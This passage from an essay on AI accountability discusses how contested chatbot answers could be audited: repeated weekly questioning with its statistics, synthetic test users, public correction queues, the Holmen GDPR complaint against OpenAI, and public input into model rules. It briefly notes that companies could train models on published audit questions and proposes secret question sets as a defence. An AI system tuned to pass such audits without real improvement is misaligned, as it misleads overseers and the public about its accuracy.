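Now suppose the company alters the model between those Mondays and the split becomes 50–50. The two answers will disagree 50 per cent of the time:

*(0.8 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.50*

An observer who saw the answer flip would have little idea whether the company had changed anything.

The laboratory therefore has to record how often the assistant gives each kind of answer. If the laboratory asks the question 200 times each Monday, the margin of error on a change from one week to the next is about eight percentage points. A fall from 80 to 50 per cent would be clear, but a fall to 76 per cent could be due to chance. To reduce the margin to four points, the laboratory would have to ask about 770 times. If it tracks 500 questions, the usual 95 per cent test would flag about 25 changes a week by chance, so it should repeat a surprising result before announcing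 it.

A single distribution of answers is not enough when an assistant personalises them. Suppose the assistant favours an animal origin 90 per cent of the time for most users, but only 40 per cent of the time for the fifth of users whose stored history suggests that they distrust health officials. The average, 80 per cent, describes neither group. A laboratory that tested only new accounts would miss the difference.

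The laboratory could create several test users with different histories, languages and countries, and publish the distribution of answers each one receives. Two of them should argue with the chatbot for the same number of rounds, one for a leak and one for an animal origin. That would show whether a chatbot changes its answer in response to good arguments or to any arguments, which the reporter's experiment left open.

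Invented users will never match the real mix of users. The company could publish weekly counts from real conversations, leaving out groups so small that a count might identify someone, but outsiders would have to trust its figures.

Collecting the answers needn't cost much. Asking each of 500 questions 200 times a week produces 100,000 answers. At two cents each, roughly what GPT-4 cost Semnani and colleagues, that is $2,000 a week per assistant, or $12,000 with six test users. Sorting the answers is harder because models used as graders can disagree badly about what is neutral, so the laboratory should publish the full texts to let others sort them again.

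Companies would also have an incentive to train their models on the published questions. The laboratory could keep half of its questions secret, replace those regularly, and publish the old ones.

### A public queue of corrections

The laboratory could show that an answer had changed, but nobody would have to explain the change or consider complaints. With a public queue, anyone could object to an answer, and a named team at the company would have to publish a decision with reasons by a deadline.

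The reporter might object that Gemini had dismissed a possibility that two US agencies took seriously. Google's team might agree, and instruct the model to report the agencies' views and how confident they were. Or the team might refuse because it believed published research should count for more than intelligence assessments based on secret evidence. A virologist who disagreed with the team's decision could challenge it in the same thread.

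The team would also have to show that its fix worked. It could ask the question 200 times before and after the change, in several different wordings, and attach both sets of answers to the decision.

Grokipedia's public queue stalled for about five months. The queue would let people object but do little to hold the company accountable unless missing a deadline carried a penalty, such as a fine or a fee refunded to the person who complained.

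If an assistant gives a billion answers a day and people object to one in a million, there will be 1,000 objections a day. Spending half an hour on each would take about 63 full-time reviewers, which a large AI company could easily afford. But AI companies have also made complaints much easier to write. *KI-genererte klager presser Datatilsynet* (Mehammer, 2026) reports that nearly half of the complaints Datatilsynet received in December 2025 were wholly or partly AI-generated, which leaves the authority less time for other work.

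The queue would also miss errors that nobody notices. In the WikiChat study, people gave GPT-4 a rating of 3.4 out of 5, close to WikiChat's 3.8, although Wikipedia supported fewer than half of GPT-4's claims. Even the conversations that people praised contained plausible falsehoods they hadn't spotted. Objections would come mostly from people with a stake in the answer, including organised groups. The company could deal first with objections that people from opposing camps support, as Community Notes does with notes, but a lone person with a private grievance would then wait longest.

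### The Holmen complaint

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian with no public role. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third, and received a 21-year sentence. None of that had happened, but the answer correctly named his home town, and he does have three sons. Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb (2025), a privacy group in Vienna, calls a "template-answer".

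On 20 March 2025 noyb took Holmen's case to Datatilsynet under the GDPR, the EU data protection law that Norway also applies. The law requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to erase or correct mistakes without delay. The group asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model so that its answers about Holmen were accurate. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine.

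OpenAI had warned users that the "probabilistic nature of machine learning" could produce false statements about real people. noyb treats this warning as an admission that the model can't meet the law's standard. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said it was still reviewing the case and researching ways to reduce such errors.

In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed the case as pending, and the last step in its log was dated 30 June 2025. noyb had argued that Norway should handle the case because OpenAI's Irish office had no real power over the model, and it accused the company of seeking "protection by inaction" from Ireland's regulator. The Irish regulator has nevertheless become the lead authority. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records an earlier complaint about ChatGPT's accuracy, which also went to Ireland and was unresolved in December 2025.

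noyb accepts that ChatGPT is less likely to repeat the story now that it searches the web. Testing this properly would be difficult. If the model still told the story once in every 1,000 answers, a laboratory that asked 200 times would miss it 82 per cent of the time (0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.82). Weekly questions are good at finding common answers and bad at finding rare, terrible ones.

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) presents the findings of four Canadian privacy authorities on ChatGPT's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models. Three ruled that OpenAI had failed to meet their laws' accuracy requirements, partly because it had never measured how accurate its models were about individuals. All four found that OpenAI gave people too little ability to correct or delete their information.

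OpenAI told the regulators that it can't remove a particular fact from a trained model, because the model doesn't store facts as separate entries. When OpenAI accepts a complaint but can't fix the answer, it adds the person's details to a blocklist that keeps them out of ChatGPT's replies. This works only if OpenAI can verify that the details belong to the person complaining, which is hard for someone with a common name. OpenAI can now also prompt the model to search the web when somebody asks about a person who has requested a correction.

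OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings but agreed to several changes, and must send the regulators evidence of its progress every quarter. That is more accountability than any voluntary design offers, but it did not come until May 2026, about a year after OpenAI retired the newer of the two models.

Wikipedia's policy on biographies of living persons, as it stood in May 2024, requires editors to immediately remove contentious material with poor or no sources, "without waiting for discussion". The usual limit of three reverts doesn't apply to these removals, and the policy asks editors to be lenient with people who remove such claims about themselves. If someone isn't a public figure, editors must seriously consider leaving out even a well-sourced accusation of crime unless a court has convicted the person.

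If somebody had written on Wikipedia that Holmen was a murderer, he could have deleted the sentence himself. If another editor had put it back, he could have gone to a dedicated noticeboard or emailed a team of volunteers, and then contacted the Wikimedia Foundation.

The policy still depends on somebody noticing a false claim. In 2005 a hoax article linking the journalist John Seigenthaler to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy stayed up for about four months. Editors can also be too quick to delete, so the policy protects well-documented allegations against public figures even if the subject dislikes them.

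An AI company could adopt the practice of removing a claim first and investigating afterwards. If a private person reports that an assistant has accused them of a crime and the receipt shows no source, the company could block the accusation the same day. noyb sought a similar legal measure when it requested a temporary limit on the use of Holmen's data, but its log records no order imposing that limit.

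### Public input to the rules

A regulator usually acts after the harm. Outsiders can also help to write the rules beforehand, and AI companies have run experiments with this.

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) trained a model to follow principles gathered from members of the public. The model showed less bias than a baseline model on nine social dimensions and did equally well in language and mathematics. It tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead of refusing to answer. A positive answer may be more pleasant than a refusal, but one about the origin of COVID-19 could still leave out much of the evidence.

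OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants each saw between five and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each one. A model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and its rankings matched theirs about 80 per cent of the time. If OpenAI was comparing answers in pairs, random guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The lab-leak question could easily fall into the last group, since one side regards a lab leak as a scientific hypothesis and the other has often called it a conspiracy theory.

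OpenAI chose the prompts, turned the disagreements into proposed changes and released the data. Its staff then decided which proposals to adopt, postpone or reject, and the company didn't check with the participants that it had understood them. It admits that a largely automated process may not seem legitimate enough. The survey made the rules somewhat easier to contest, but participants had no way to appeal and OpenAI had no duty to follow their views.

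*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public constitution involved a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern. Majority rule is a reasonable way to decide whether an assistant should volunteer moral opinions, but a bad way to decide where a virus came from. A public panel could usefully settle a narrower question, such as whether assistants should report intelligence assessments whose evidence is secret, and leave specialists to apply the rule.

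Landemore's *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly, independent of AI companies and national governments, to decide how fast AI should develop. A similar assembly could set rules for contested answers. It would be slow and expensive, and companies may be tempted to save money by having models play the citizens. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested simulated participants and argues against letting them stand in for the public in policy decisions.

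### One official answer

Critics could object that public rulings would give each question one official answer. The reporter got different answers from Gemini and Grok, which was useful because it showed that the matter was in dispute. If a respected body had ruled on the origin of COVID-19 in 2020, it might well have classed the lab-leak hypothesis as a conspiracy theory. Every assistant could then have repeated that, and people with new evidence would have had to get the ruling overturned instead of just publishing.

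Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, also worries that people who rely on models that are usually right may stop trying to understand the reasons for what they believe. An official ruling could make this worse, even if it was correct.

The objection applies to links to a single Wikipedia article, and even more to the correction queue and the outside body. It doesn't apply to receipts or weekly questions, which record answers without judging them.

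One reply is that each company already gives something close to an official answer in private. Gemini gave users its "strongly favors" answer without any hearing. A published decision would at least show who made the choice and why. This is a good argument for publishing decisions, but not for making every company follow the same one.

A body could also rule only on how assistants present a dispute. It might decide that they should name the agencies and scientists on each side and give their stated confidence, without deciding which side is right. That would help, but the Gaza article shows how much a ruling on presentation can settle. If assistants must give the two theories equal space, readers will think the evidence for each is equally strong.

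Rulings could expire after two years, or reopen when someone produces important new evidence, as a Wikipedia request for comment can. Several bodies could also issue separate rulings, so companies could choose which to follow and users could compare them. OpenAI has suggested it might one day offer several defaults that reflect different values. Having several versions would preserve disagreement between assistants, but users could pick the one they already agreed with, which is also a risk with Larry Sanger's competing articles.

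In the United States, the law may rule out the most alarming version, government control. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier, 2026) argues that government regulation of what AI constitutions contain faces obstacles under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. A voluntary body would avoid that problem, but a company could leave if it disliked a ruling.
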